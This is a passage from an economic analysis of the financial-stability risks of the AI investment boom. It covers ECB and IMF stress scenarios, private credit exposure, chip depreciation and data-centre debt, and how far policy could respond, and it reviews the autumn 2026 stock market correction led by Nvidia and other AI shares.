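These arrangements aren't fraud, and they can be good business. Car makers have lent money to car buyers for a century, and demand for cars is real. But car buyers repay their loans mostly from wages earned outside the car industry, while an AI developer must repay its backers from sales of AI, which are what investors are trying to forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI have large and fast-growing revenue from outside customers, so their case is far from the extreme in the example. Company accounts make it difficult to establish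 how far, because they don't separate a supplier's sales to customers it has funded from its other sales.

### The private credit scenario

Some AI borrowers use private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly to companies. These loans are rarely traded, so they have no market price, and outsiders know little about them. The US private credit market was worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024.

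For the May 2026 Review, Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets*, estimated what a severe shock would cost euro area institutions. Kalin Nikolov, who co-wrote the August post three months later, was one of them. They built the shock in three stages:

1. Borrowers default on private credit. A tenth of ordinary borrowers fail, and lenders lose half of what these borrowers owed. Among software companies 30% fail, and lenders lose 80%.
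2. Software companies also default on riskier bonds and on leveraged loans, which banks arrange for heavily indebted companies and sell to investors.
3. Markets panic. Share prices fall 30%, and the value of riskier bonds falls 25%.

The first stage implies a loss of 5% on ordinary loans (0.10 × 0.50) and 24% on loans to software companies (0.30 × 0.80). The table shows each group's exposure to private credit and what it would lose in all three stages combined. The percentages for insurers' and pension funds' losses come from the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

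| | Direct exposure to private credit | Share of total assets | Loss in all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | €211 billion | 2.3% | About 4% of assets |
| Pension funds | €52 billion | 1.4% | 5–6% of assets |
| Banks | €62.5 billion | 0.2% | At most 1.3% of equity |

Private credit itself causes little of the damage. If a fifth of insurers' private credit went to software companies (an illustrative guess), insurers would lose about €19 billion in the first stage, compared with about €370 billion for a loss of 4% of their assets. By far the largest part of the damage comes from the third stage, and for insurers and pension funds mainly from the fall in shares. Banks lose little because they have lent small amounts and are first in line for repayment.

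Cera and colleagues judged that private credit alone is currently unlikely to threaten financial stability in the euro area. They noted that American subprime mortgages were worth 10.9% of US output in 2006, while private credit is worth 4.7%. Private credit funds also borrow less, and their funding is mostly long-term. But they warned that the danger would grow if private credit became an important source of money for data centres and the expected AI revenue then did not appear.

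The scenario is limited as evidence about an AI bust in two ways. Cera and colleagues assumed the 30% fall in shares, so the scenario can't show that defaults would cause one. They also gave the worst losses to software companies because investors fear that better AI will destroy those companies' business. In that case, lenders would lose money because AI succeeded, whereas companies that build data centres would be most at risk if AI disappointed. Euro area lenders would need to worry about both risks.

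The August post's focus on shares is defensible given the present size of the exposures. Lagarde wrote that an AI shock would probably reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, since exposure to AI debt "remains low for now". That exposure could grow, given how quickly AI companies are borrowing. The same investors are buying both the shares and the debt. American technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of euro area non-banks' shareholdings, and investment funds have begun to buy the companies' bonds too, according to Colliander.

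### Whether insurers and pension funds are safer lenders

Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo Global Management, thinks the debt makes AI investment more stable than earlier technology booms. In his Sintra paper he argues that the dot-com boom relied on the stock market and short-term bank credit, which can both disappear quickly. Pension funds, insurers and governments' investment funds provide much more of the money for AI, and they can wait for returns. A pension fund that owes its members money in twenty years is a better owner of a twenty-year data centre than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. If AI disappoints, Slok expects a slower and more orderly correction.

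Apollo is one of the largest private credit firms and owns a life insurer, so it profits from the lending that Slok defends. But his argument about runs is sound, and Cera and colleagues also consider insurers and pension funds well placed to withstand market losses. Slok also cites research by Antonio Coppola, which found that insurers are "safe hands" in downturns, when other investors sell.

Some investors who finance AI are less patient. American private credit funds that let investors withdraw money at regular intervals faced large withdrawal requests in early 2026, and some limited payments, the ECB reported in May. The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had borrowed to bet on AI, nearly collapsed in July when its bets failed, and the money it managed shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion, according to Colliander. Even euro area insurers and pension funds cut their riskier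 holdings when war broke out in the Middle East.

Waiting also doesn't protect a lender if the asset wears out before the loan ends. A data centre's building may last twenty years, but the chips inside usually cost more than the building, and hyperscalers assume in their accounts that chips last about five or six years. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $8 an hour in 2023, when the chips were scarce, and a little over $2 an hour two years later.

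Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, spending $4 billion on the building and power supply and $6 billion on chips. It borrows $8 billion, to be repaid in equal parts over twenty years, so after five years it still owes $6 billion. If the chips are then worthless and the building has lost a quarter of its value, the lender's security is worth only $3 billion. The company must also find $6 billion for new chips if it wants to keep its customers. If the chips last eight years instead, the security is still worth $5.25 billion after five years, which nearly covers the debt. Slok's twenty-year data centre therefore depends on how long today's chips will keep earning money, which nobody yet knows. Old chips would stay in use if computing power were scarce, but would be the first to stand idle if there were a surplus.

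Lenders can avoid some of this risk by financing long-lived assets instead of chips. Hyperion's $27 billion, for example, pays only for buildings, power and cooling. But a huge data centre in rural Louisiana is worth little unless somebody fills it with chips, and Meta can leave after four years.

Slok responds that hyperscalers guarantee many of these loans, so lenders face the same risk as owners of a hyperscaler's bonds and have a building as additional security. This is true where the guarantee covers the whole loan, but Meta's guarantee at Hyperion is capped, and smaller AI companies often have no such guarantor. Guarantees also move the risk to the hyperscalers, and they are among the commitments that worry the ECB.

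## Scenario estimates and the room for policy to respond

A fall in AI shares would hit savers, lenders and companies at the same time, so adding up each group's losses separately can miss how they would make each other worse. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated the combined effect of a moderate fall in AI shares and generally tighter credit. In its scenario, global growth falls by 0.4 percentage points in a year, which would be a noticeable slowdown but not a global recession.

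Andersson and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which a correction comes with wider market turmoil "that policymakers cannot easily calm". They think central banks and governments have less room to respond than after the dot-com boom. The IMF also sees little room at present. But inflation is the main obstacle to cutting interest rates in 2026, and a slump in AI investment could reduce it.

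### How a scenario exercise works

Economists begin with a baseline, their forecast if nothing unusual happens. They then assume a shock, such as a 30% fall in share prices, and use a model to estimate how households, firms and banks would react:

effect of the shock = growth with the shock − growth in the baseline

The fall in prices is an assumption in the model, so the result can't show how likely a fall is. The economists would have to estimate that probability separately. If a shock that lowers growth by 0.4 points has a one-in-four chance, it lowers expected growth by only 0.1 points. An insurer or a finance ministry may still care more about the 0.4-point loss, because it has to survive the bad case.

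### What the IMF estimated

The IMF built its scenario in October 2025 and used it again in its January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). The baseline then was global growth of 3.3% in 2026, which the shock would have reduced to 2.9%. The same shock would lower the IMF's October 2026 forecast from 3.1% to 2.7%.

The AI scenario is slightly worse than the energy shock that the world economy has just absorbed from the war in the Middle East. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF estimates that if nobody had adapted to the strait's closure, the world economy would have grown 0.9 percentage points less in 2026. Producers rerouted oil or pumped more elsewhere, and countries drew on their stocks, which reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

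The 0.4 figure covers a fall in AI shares "as part of a general tightening of financial conditions", which also makes credit more expensive for borrowers unconnected to AI. The Nation Thailand's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble* mistakenly attributed the whole loss to the fall in shares. The scenario assumes only a "moderate" fall, which the January report doesn't quantify. A repeat of the dot-com crash would presumably cause a much larger loss.

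According to the IMF, if AI fell short of expectations, technology companies would build less, other firms would spend less on adopting AI, and shareholders would cut their spending. Countries that export chips and computer equipment would lose sales, and tighter credit would spread the damage to everyone else.

The loss of investment could be large in the United States. The IMF estimates that technology spending added about 0.3 percentage points to annual American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. If that spending stopped growing, the 0.3 points would disappear. If it shrank as fast as it had been rising, growth would be about 0.6 points lower than before. By January, IT investment had reached its highest share of American output since 2001 (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*).

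The euro area has less to lose in this way because the IMF finds that it has benefited less from the investment boom than other regions. According to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026), the countries whose growth forecasts the IMF raised most in October because of AI were hardware suppliers, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. These countries would also be among the first to suffer if orders stopped. Europe's larger risks are shareholders' losses and tighter credit.

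The loss of wealth depends on the size of the stock market as well as on the size of the fall:

wealth lost ÷ GDP = (market value ÷ GDP) × percentage fall

If a country's shares are worth one and a half times its GDP, a 30% fall destroys wealth equal to 45% of GDP. If they are worth twice its GDP, a 22.5% fall destroys as much. The Nation Thailand reports that the IMF thinks American shares may be less overvalued than in the dot-com bubble but are worth more relative to the economy. The same percentage fall would therefore reduce spending by more than it would have then.

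The IMF also estimated that, if AI does better than expected, rapid adoption could add up to 0.3 percentage points to global growth in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term. One year's gain at the top of the medium-term range would be twice the loss in the bad scenario, while at the bottom it would take four years to make up that loss.

### What would happen to banks

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the October 2026 edition of the IMF's twice-yearly financial stability report, which includes a stress test of the world's banks. In a severe downturn, banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

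These banks would not necessarily fail. Suppose a bank must hold €10 of capital for every €100 of loans, and starts with €13. If it loses €4, it falls below the minimum but can still repay its depositors. It would probably lend less until it had rebuilt its capital. The test assumes a general downturn, so the 22% is not an estimate of the effect of an AI bust.

Vamvakidis and Wu point out that funds that lend directly to companies have promised many of them further loans on demand. In a panic, companies may ask for the money just when the funds are short of cash, a weakness that a test of banks alone would miss. The IMF reviewed 14 circular financing deals since 2023, in which AI firms received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If a few of those firms got into difficulty, their suppliers' revenue forecasts and the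 value of the debt would fall together.

In October 2025, Bank of England staff examined how a fall in prices could spread, without assuming a fall of any particular size or estimating the loss of output. One way was through borrowing that no single lender can see in full. The investment firm Archegos, for example, had bet on technology companies through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank passes on the gains and losses on a share in exchange for a fee and a deposit. Each bank knew only about its own contracts with Archegos. When prices dropped in March 2021, Archegos couldn't pay, and the banks lost billions of dollars.

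The staff's other example, commodities, is less convincing. A one-gigawatt data centre needs an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes of copper. The staff cite the nickel market in 2022, when large margin calls threatened to cause defaults and forced the London Metal Exchange's clearing house to suspend trading. But those margin calls followed a sudden rise in the price of nickel, whereas an AI bust would lower the price of copper. Mining companies and anyone who had borrowed to bet on more data centres would lose money.

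The Bank of England's staff concluded that a fall in AI shares "would not necessarily" have severe consequences for financial stability, because until 2025 the boom had mostly involved shares and little debt, but they expected the danger to grow. They cite a Morgan Stanley forecast of $2.9 trillion in AI infrastructure spending between 2025 and 2028, of which $1.5 trillion would have to come from outside investors and lenders. Borrowing has grown since their analysis, which weakens their reason for thinking the consequences might not be severe.

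| Exercise | Assumed fall in shares | What else it includes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, growth scenario | "Moderate", AI shares | Tighter credit generally | Global growth 0.4 points lower in 2026 |
| IMF, bank stress test | Not specific to AI | A severe general downturn | Banks with 22% of global assets below capital limits |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | None | Hidden borrowing, commodities, investment, household wealth, bank lending | None given |
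| ECB staff, May 2026 | 30% | Defaults on private credit and risky bonds | Insurers lose about 4% of assets, pension funds 5–6%; banks at most 1.3% of equity |

The two results for banks differ because the ECB's economists counted losses on particular loans and securities, while the IMF tested banks against a downturn in the whole economy. Banks have little money in AI directly and a great deal in mortgages and business loans. An AI bust would therefore threaten them mainly by causing a recession, which the ECB's exercise leaves out. None of the four exercises combines a fall of a stated size in AI shares, a run on funds and a recession, the combination that most worries Andersson and colleagues.

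### Whether other official bodies expect a fall

The IMF and the Bank of England think a fall in AI shares is possible and would be harmful, but they don't call it likely. The IMF came closest in October 2025, when its models put share prices well above what fundamentals justified (A.Moneim, 2025, *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt*). But it said only that this raised the risk of disorderly corrections if something else went wrong.

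In the foreword to that month's *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF (2025) added that high profit expectations might not be met, "as often happens when new general-purpose technologies are introduced". The August post makes a similar argument from history, but the IMF concluded only that a fall is a risk to watch.

A year later the IMF named an AI correction as one of three main dangers to financial markets, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. Athanasios Vamvakidis told reporters that it was just one of the risks (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The IMF's central forecast has global growth rising to 3.4% in 2027, even though it assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. Its economists would have forecast lower growth if they thought a damaging crash in 2027 was more likely than not. But Andersson and colleagues gave no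 date for the fall, so their warning and the IMF's forecast could both be right if it comes later, for example in 2029.

The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* gives a better reason than the August post does for thinking that shares could fall even if AI succeeds. Competition between AI companies could become so intense that they can't charge much more than their costs. The economy would then become more productive, but customers would receive most of the benefit and shareholders would be disappointed. British railway investors had a similar experience in the 1840s. Unlike the theory about risk premiums, this explanation doesn't depend on how strongly investors dislike risk, and anyone can check it by watching AI companies' prices and profit margins.

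### Whether inflation leaves room to cut interest rates

A central bank cuts interest rates in a slump so that households and firms borrow and spend more. It has little room to cut if rates are already near zero, because people would hold cash rather than accept rates far below that. It also has little room if inflation is too high, because a cut would raise inflation further.

Andersson and colleagues don't say which of these they mean, and they give no interest rates or inflation figures for either period. The difference matters because in 2026 the two kinds of room are moving in opposite directions. In its November Review, the ECB says major central banks are tightening policy in response to inflation caused by energy prices, and investors expect further rate rises. Each rise puts rates further above zero, which leaves more to cut later, but the high inflation that prompted it is a reason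 not to cut now.

The change during the year is clear from the IMF's forecasts:

| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global inflation in 2026 | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Global inflation in 2027 | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Core inflation back at 2% in the euro area | 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Core inflation back at 2% in the United States | 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Average oil price in 2026 | $62 | $96 |

Core inflation leaves out volatile items such as energy and food, so the delay until 2028 suggests that higher energy costs are spreading to other prices. In January the IMF still expected the Federal Reserve to keep cutting rates and the ECB to leave them unchanged.

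Interest rates have risen at the end of a technology boom before. The IMF notes that the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000 to contain inflation. The NASDAQ peaked in March 2000, and the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in January 2001. High inflation in August 2026 therefore doesn't prove that central banks would be unable to help after a crash.

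A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows what the answer depends on:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it normally could. Central banks don't follow the rule mechanically, but it describes the trade-off they face. The figures below are illustrative.

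| | Inflation | Output gap | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slump | 3% | 0 | 5.5% |
| Slump, inflation unchanged | 3% | −2% | 4.5% |
| Slump, inflation falls | 2% | −2% | 3% |
| Slump, oil pushes inflation up | 4% | −2% | 6% |

In the second row, the central bank can cut its rate by one point even though inflation is above 2%. In the third, the slump also lowers inflation, and the bank can cut by two and a half points. In the last, a rise in oil prices outweighs the slump, and the bank has to raise its rate. A central bank may also have been slow to raise rates before the slump. If its rate is only 3% by then instead of 5.5%, the second row still gives a rate above 3%, so the bank has no reason to cut.

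The dot-com crash resembled the third row, because much of the inflationary pressure came from the boom and faded with it. An AI crash in 2026 would be a mixed case. The IMF thinks the investment boom is pushing up the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, which makes rate cuts harder to justify, especially in the United States. A collapse in AI investment would remove that upward pressure, but inflationary pressure from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would remain. The IMF assumes the strait will stay closed until March 2027.

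The claim about interest rates therefore seems right for now, but may not stay right for long. If energy prices fall in 2027 as the IMF expects, and central banks have raised rates in the meantime, they could have more room to cut by 2028 than they had when the August post appeared. The worst time for a crash would be during the energy shock, when they have less room to respond.

In January, the IMF suggested that central banks cut interest rates gradually after a fall in demand if inflation was at or close to target, and be more cautious if it was not. The Nation Thailand reports that the IMF also wanted them to be ready to cut rapidly if AI shares fell. By October, far fewer central banks could have followed that advice without worrying about inflation.

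### How much governments could spend

Vamvakidis and Wu think that governments and central banks can now do far less than they once could to help an economy through a shock, because of high public debt, renewed inflation and higher borrowing costs. They compare the present with the past in general, not with 2000, but their view supports the August post. In January the IMF projected that government debt worldwide would exceed 100% of GDP by the end of the decade. Long-term government bond yields have since reached their highest levels in two decades, and the ECB expects them to rise further, according to Xinhua.

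High debt doesn't stop a government from borrowing in a slump. Spending an extra 1% of GDP adds about one point to its debt, whether it starts at 60% of GDP or 110%. Higher debt makes it more exposed to a change in what investors charge:

extra interest per year = debt × rise in yield × share of debt refinanced

If a government owes 100% of GDP and yields rise by one percentage point, it pays an extra 1% of GDP a year once it has replaced all its old bonds. If it refinances a seventh of its debt each year, the extra cost in the first year is only 0.14% of GDP. But investors may look ahead, demand still higher yields and make the debt more expensive. Vamvakidis and Wu think such a spiral has become more likely, partly because many investors in government bonds now use borrowed money and may have to sell quickly.

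A share crash can also help governments borrow, since frightened investors often move their money into government bonds. In the euro area, investors are choosier about which government's bonds they hold, because they can switch between countries without changing currency. Germany would probably have room to spend, but a heavily indebted member's yields might rise when it most needed to borrow.

The amount a government needs to spend also matters. If all shares fell by 30%, euro area households would cut their spending by perhaps 0.27% of GDP a year, and even indebted governments could offset most of that. Some of this help would be automatic, because people who earn less pay less tax and people who lose their jobs receive benefits. Where taxes are 40% of GDP, a 1% fall in output reduces tax payments by roughly 0.4% of GDP. The IMF recommends letting these changes work and limiting any further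 help to those worst hit, with a fixed end date. A shortage of fiscal room would become serious if a crash also caused a banking crisis or a long recession.

### Tools that don't need low interest rates

A sound fund or bank that has run out of cash needs a loan more than a lower interest rate. Central banks can make emergency loans at the current rate, and they can use currency swap lines to supply each other with dollars or euros to lend to their domestic banks. Neither requires them to stop fighting inflation. Andersson and colleagues mention only interest rates and fiscal policy, so their comparison with the dot-com years leaves out the tools that would matter most in a panic.

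Buying bonds is harder to reconcile with high inflation. In March 2020 the ECB's purchases calmed markets and made borrowing cheaper, and it wanted both effects, whereas in 2026 it would want only to calm markets. Central banks have also been shrinking their bond holdings, which Vamvakidis and Wu think may be making yields more volatile. A central bank could buy bonds briefly and sell them later, but it would have to persuade people that it hadn't changed its mind about inflation.

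Rescues also change behavior before the next crisis, because a hedge fund that expects the central bank to step in has less reason to keep cash or limit its borrowing. The IMF worries that repeated support will encourage such risk-taking, and that central banks may eventually hesitate to raise interest rates for fear of destabilizing the markets they have supported.

The usual answer is to make rules in advance. Bank regulators can already require extra capital in good years and release it in a slump. If a bank needs €10 of capital for every €100 of loans, releasing €100 million lets it absorb €100 million of losses without cutting its lending by €1 billion. On 2 December, Vujčić supported keeping these buffers and the limits on household borrowing, while leaving room to adjust them, according to EconoTimes.

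Non-banks have fewer such protections, which the ECB acknowledged in its November Review, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). MLex's *Policy action needed on non-banks amid high financial stability risks, ECB says* (2026) reports that the ECB had called in May for a comprehensive response to their borrowing and shortages of cash. In November it argued that rules for non-banks should be macroprudential, meaning that regulators should look at the whole financial system as well as at each firm. A fund manager who sells bonds early in a panic may protect her own investors, but if hundreds of managers sell at the same time, they may not find enough buyers.

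Safer funds, however, may finance less of what Europe wants to build. Vujčić said in November that "Europe needs more market-based finance", and Morningstar links this to a shortage of investment in risky new businesses. EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026) also reports that he wants the expansion and the safeguards to go together. But a fund that has to keep more cash can't put that money into start-ups, and its investors earn less. If shares return 7% a year and cash 2%, holding an extra 5% of a fund in cash lowers the fund's return by 0.25 percentage points a year, which is more than many index funds charge in fees.

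The cost is easier to justify for a fund that owns small companies' bonds than for an index fund, which can sell its Microsoft and Nvidia shares in minutes. Limits on borrowing would do more to prevent forced sales of AI shares.

Vamvakidis and Wu also suggest higher capital requirements for banks and caps on their lending to AI companies, private credit and other non-banks. Regulators already supervise banks closely, so this would be quicker than writing new rules for every kind of fund. But it could push borrowers towards lenders that regulators know less about.

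European rules can do little about the price of AI shares. The Magnificent Seven were worth about $20 trillion in late 2025, and euro area households' holdings of €440 billion were between 2% and 3% of that. Even if every European fund kept its shares, the price would fall if American investors sold theirs.

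## How markets moved after the warning

AI shares rose at first, then fell in the autumn of 2026. The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October, seven weeks after the August post, and then lost 11.6% by 20 November. By 4 December it had regained about two fifths of that loss and was 5.8% below its level on the day of the post.

A correction, in the usual sense, therefore came within about three months of the warning. This is only weak evidence for Andersson and colleagues' reasoning, because corrections are common and trouble at one company, Nvidia, caused a good part of this one. The fall was also too small and brief to test most of what they wrote about damage in Europe.

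### From the record to the low

The post appeared near the top of the market. Four days earlier, the S&P 500 had closed at a record 7,798.99, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500 notches record-high close as US rate-hike worries ease* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance on strong earnings, lower oil prices* (2026) reports that chip shares had just recovered from a steep fall in July, when analysts feared that data centres were using up the cash of the companies building them.

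Investors showed no sign of reacting to the post. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on 17 August, with communication services and everyday consumer goods falling most. Xinhua's *纽约股市三大股指17日下跌* (2026) lists the closing levels. On 27 August, Nvidia gained 8.7% on strong results.

| Close on | S&P 500 | From 17 August | From 6 October | Nasdaq Composite | From 17 August | From 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
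| 17 August | 7,745 | | | 26,645 | | |
| 6 October | 7,819 | +1.0% | | 27,600 | +3.6% | |
| 13 November | 7,562 | −2.4% | −3.3% | 25,136 | −5.7% | −8.9% |
| 20 November | 6,910 | −10.8% | −11.6% | 22,618 | −15.1% | −18.1% |
| 27 November | 7,298 | −5.8% | −6.7% | 24,130 | −9.4% | −12.6% |
| 4 December | 7,297 | −5.8% | −6.7% | 24,187 | −9.2% | −12.4% |

The first big fall came on 5 November, when the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%. Both partly recovered over the following week. On 12 November the S&P 500 began a run of seven daily losses, its longest since the start of the pandemic. The run ended with a 3.7% fall on 20 November, which took the index more than 10% below its record for the first time since the correction of March 2025. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) calls that week the worst for American shares since April 2025.

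The next week was the stock market's best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). On 4 December the S&P 500 fell another 1.5%, which erased that week's gains but left the index well above its November low.

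The largest AI shares fell much further than the indices:

| | 5 November, late morning | 20 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More than 7% | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| AMD | More than 15% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Broadcom | | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Micron | | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| CoreWeave | 14.9% | 12.0% | |

Nvidia's shares fell more than 40% between 6 October and 20 November, according to Xinhua. *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (이, 2026), a Korean market report, puts the loss at about 48%. Anthropic, which had listed the day before, fell 8.5% but stayed above its offer price.

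### Which causes fit the timing

Market reporters have to explain every large fall within hours, and they usually pick whatever news is at hand. On 5 November, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) attributed the fall in New York to Democratic victories in the midterm elections. The next day, *European Stocks Tumble On AI Regulation Fears*, a news agency report, attributed the fall in Europe to fear of tighter rules from the Trump administration. A safer test of such explanations is whether prices moved when the news came out and whether the shares that fell were the ones the news affected.

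Several candidates who wanted to slow the construction of data centres won in the US midterm elections on Tuesday 3 November. The S&P 500 had its best day in three months on Wednesday, then fell sharply on Thursday, according to BNN Bloomberg's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Investors bought shares on the first full trading day after the vote, which counts against the election as the main cause of Thursday's fall. But chip shares fell that Wednesday while the rest of the market rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026), as one would expect if investors feared for data centres in particular. The election probably contributed to Thursday's fall, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) says nobody has established it as the only cause.

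Higher rates explain individual days better than the whole decline. On 14 October a report of faster inflation raised expectations of rate rises, and the S&P 500 had its worst day since July. Over the whole period, however, long-term rates fell, which on its own would have raised share prices. The yield on ten-year American government bonds was about 5.28% on 6 October, when shares set their record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). It was 5.05% on 19 November and 5.02% on 4 December.

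The fall of 19 November looks more like a reaction to interest rates, since more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 lost value, including many with little connection to AI. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about the Federal Reserve, whose latest minutes showed support for another rate rise in December. But the Federal Reserve published those minutes the day before, when the index fell only 0.2%, and traders had considered the rate rise nearly certain since at least 16 November.

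**Nvidia's own troubles** fit the timing of the second fall best. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in the week of 9 November, the same week the S&P 500 began its seven-day slide. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, the day news outlets reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, was examining its accounts. On 4 December the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report, and the shares fell again.

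Nvidia was worth almost $6 trillion on 6 October, very roughly 9% of the S&P 500, so its fall alone moved the index a good deal. A fall of 40% to 48% would have lowered the index by about four percentage points. The other companies together would then have lost only 8% or 9%, less than a correction.

Shares in AMD, Nvidia's competitor, fell about as much as Nvidia's on both 20 November and 4 December, so trouble inside Nvidia can't fully explain the falls. If investors had doubted only Nvidia's management and accounts, they should have expected AMD to win customers. One possible link is circular financing, because an investor who begins to doubt Nvidia's reported sales may also doubt how much demand there is for anybody's AI chips.

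The fear that AI companies are spending too much has been around since at least July, so it can't explain why shares fell on one day and not another. The news about OpenAI was more specific. Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target.

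The shares that fell on 4 December fit this explanation well. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) lists CoreWeave and other data-centre companies among the losers. Most shares outside technology held up better. AI shares fell even though weak employment figures that morning had made further interest rate rises in 2027 less likely. However, the reports about Nvidia and OpenAI came out on the same day, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the fall each caused.

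### Did Europe fall too?

European shares fell, as the August post said they would. The Euro Stoxx 50 closed on 20 November at its lowest level since May, according to the German-language market report *Europa-Schluss* (2026). A later edition of *Europa-Schluss* (2026) reports another low on 25 November, with AI shares again pulling the index down. Both closes must have been below the 17 August level, so a saver who owned only euro area shares had also lost money since the post.

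A low since May shows that European shares fell but not by how much, so it can't show whether their lower valuations gave them any protection. European and US shares didn't move in step, since the Euro Stoxx 50 reached its second low in a week when the S&P 500 gained 5.6%.

Shares fell even harder in Asian countries that make AI hardware. The main indices of Japan and South Korea each lost more than 5% before trading opened in New York on 20 November, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). The fall was international, as TechCentral's headline about a global crash had suggested, but few people would call it a crash, because the S&P 500 fell 11.6% and recovered part of that within a week.

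### Did funds face a run?

There is little direct evidence so far about withdrawals from European funds. The ECB's holdings data covering November won't appear before the end of February 2027, and they will compare only the start and end of the quarter. A fund that lost a tenth of its money in the third week of November and regained it in December would show no change.

On 20 November 2026 investors bought American government bonds, and the ten-year yield dropped by as much as 0.14 percentage points. This indirectly suggests that investors were moving money out of shares by choice rather than in a general scramble for cash. In March 2020, by contrast, funds that needed cash sold their safest assets first, which put pressure on government bonds.

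The quick rebound shows that no lasting spiral of withdrawals and forced sales took hold. There could still have been a short burst of forced selling, since prices often recover once the forced sellers have finished. Funds that promise twice the daily return of technology shares must have sold on 20 November.

### Did credit tighten?

Falling government bond yields don't show that companies could borrow cheaply. The usual measure is the spread:

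spread = yield on a company's bonds − yield on government bonds of the same length

Suppose a data-centre company pays 7% to borrow when the government pays 5.05%. If the government's yield falls to 4.91% and the company's falls only to 6.96%, the company borrows slightly more cheaply, but the spread between the two widens from 1.95 to 2.05 percentage points. Investors are demanding more compensation for the risk that the company won't repay.

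Some professional investors believed that money for AI was becoming scarcer. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, an investment firm, described a market with "slowing data center buildouts, reduced funding sources for AI-related projects" and slower growth in technology earnings. The Korea Times also mentions concern about borrowing. These are opinions, and share prices can fall because investors expect lenders to become stricter, even if none has. Wider spreads on the bonds of Oracle or data-centre companies would be better evidence that funding was becoming scarcer, particularly if they lasted after share prices recovered.

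### Did the technology keep advancing?

Share prices fell while AI developers continued to release better models throughout the autumn, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2. This confirmed the claim in the August post that had seemed most surprising. But the post's rational explanation also requires expected profits to hold up while the risk premium rises.

A simpler explanation is that the news in these weeks gave investors reason to expect lower profits from OpenAI, one of the most important customers for chips and data centres. GPT-6.2 had got a muted response, and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing for two months. OpenAI may have been losing business to competitors while demand for AI as a whole kept growing. But strong competition would also hurt shareholders, as the IMF had warned in April.

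AI shares also did not behave as if their risk had spread to the whole economy. On 4 December technology shares lost more than 3.8%, but five of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose, so an investor who also owned shares in other industries could have avoided much of the loss that day. The 20 November fall fits the rational explanation better, since ten of the eleven sectors fell. Two days are too few to settle the matter, and even on 20 November technology fell about twice as far as the next worst sector.

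The overconfidence explanation is no easier to confirm. Investors became less enthusiastic about AI, but they had received bad news about Nvidia and OpenAI that would have made even sensible investors less enthusiastic.

### Did policymakers have less room?

The Federal Reserve's plans are consistent with the August post. On 20 November, with the S&P 500 in a correction, traders still considered a quarter-point rate rise on 9 December nearly certain. On 4 December they put the chance at about 95%. Few people would have expected a fall this small to prompt a rate cut, but traders evidently thought the Federal Reserve would keep raising rates despite it.

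The AI boom was part of its reason. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, warned on 19 November that building data centres and spending in anticipation of future wealth could overheat the economy. A lasting slump in AI investment would weaken that argument.

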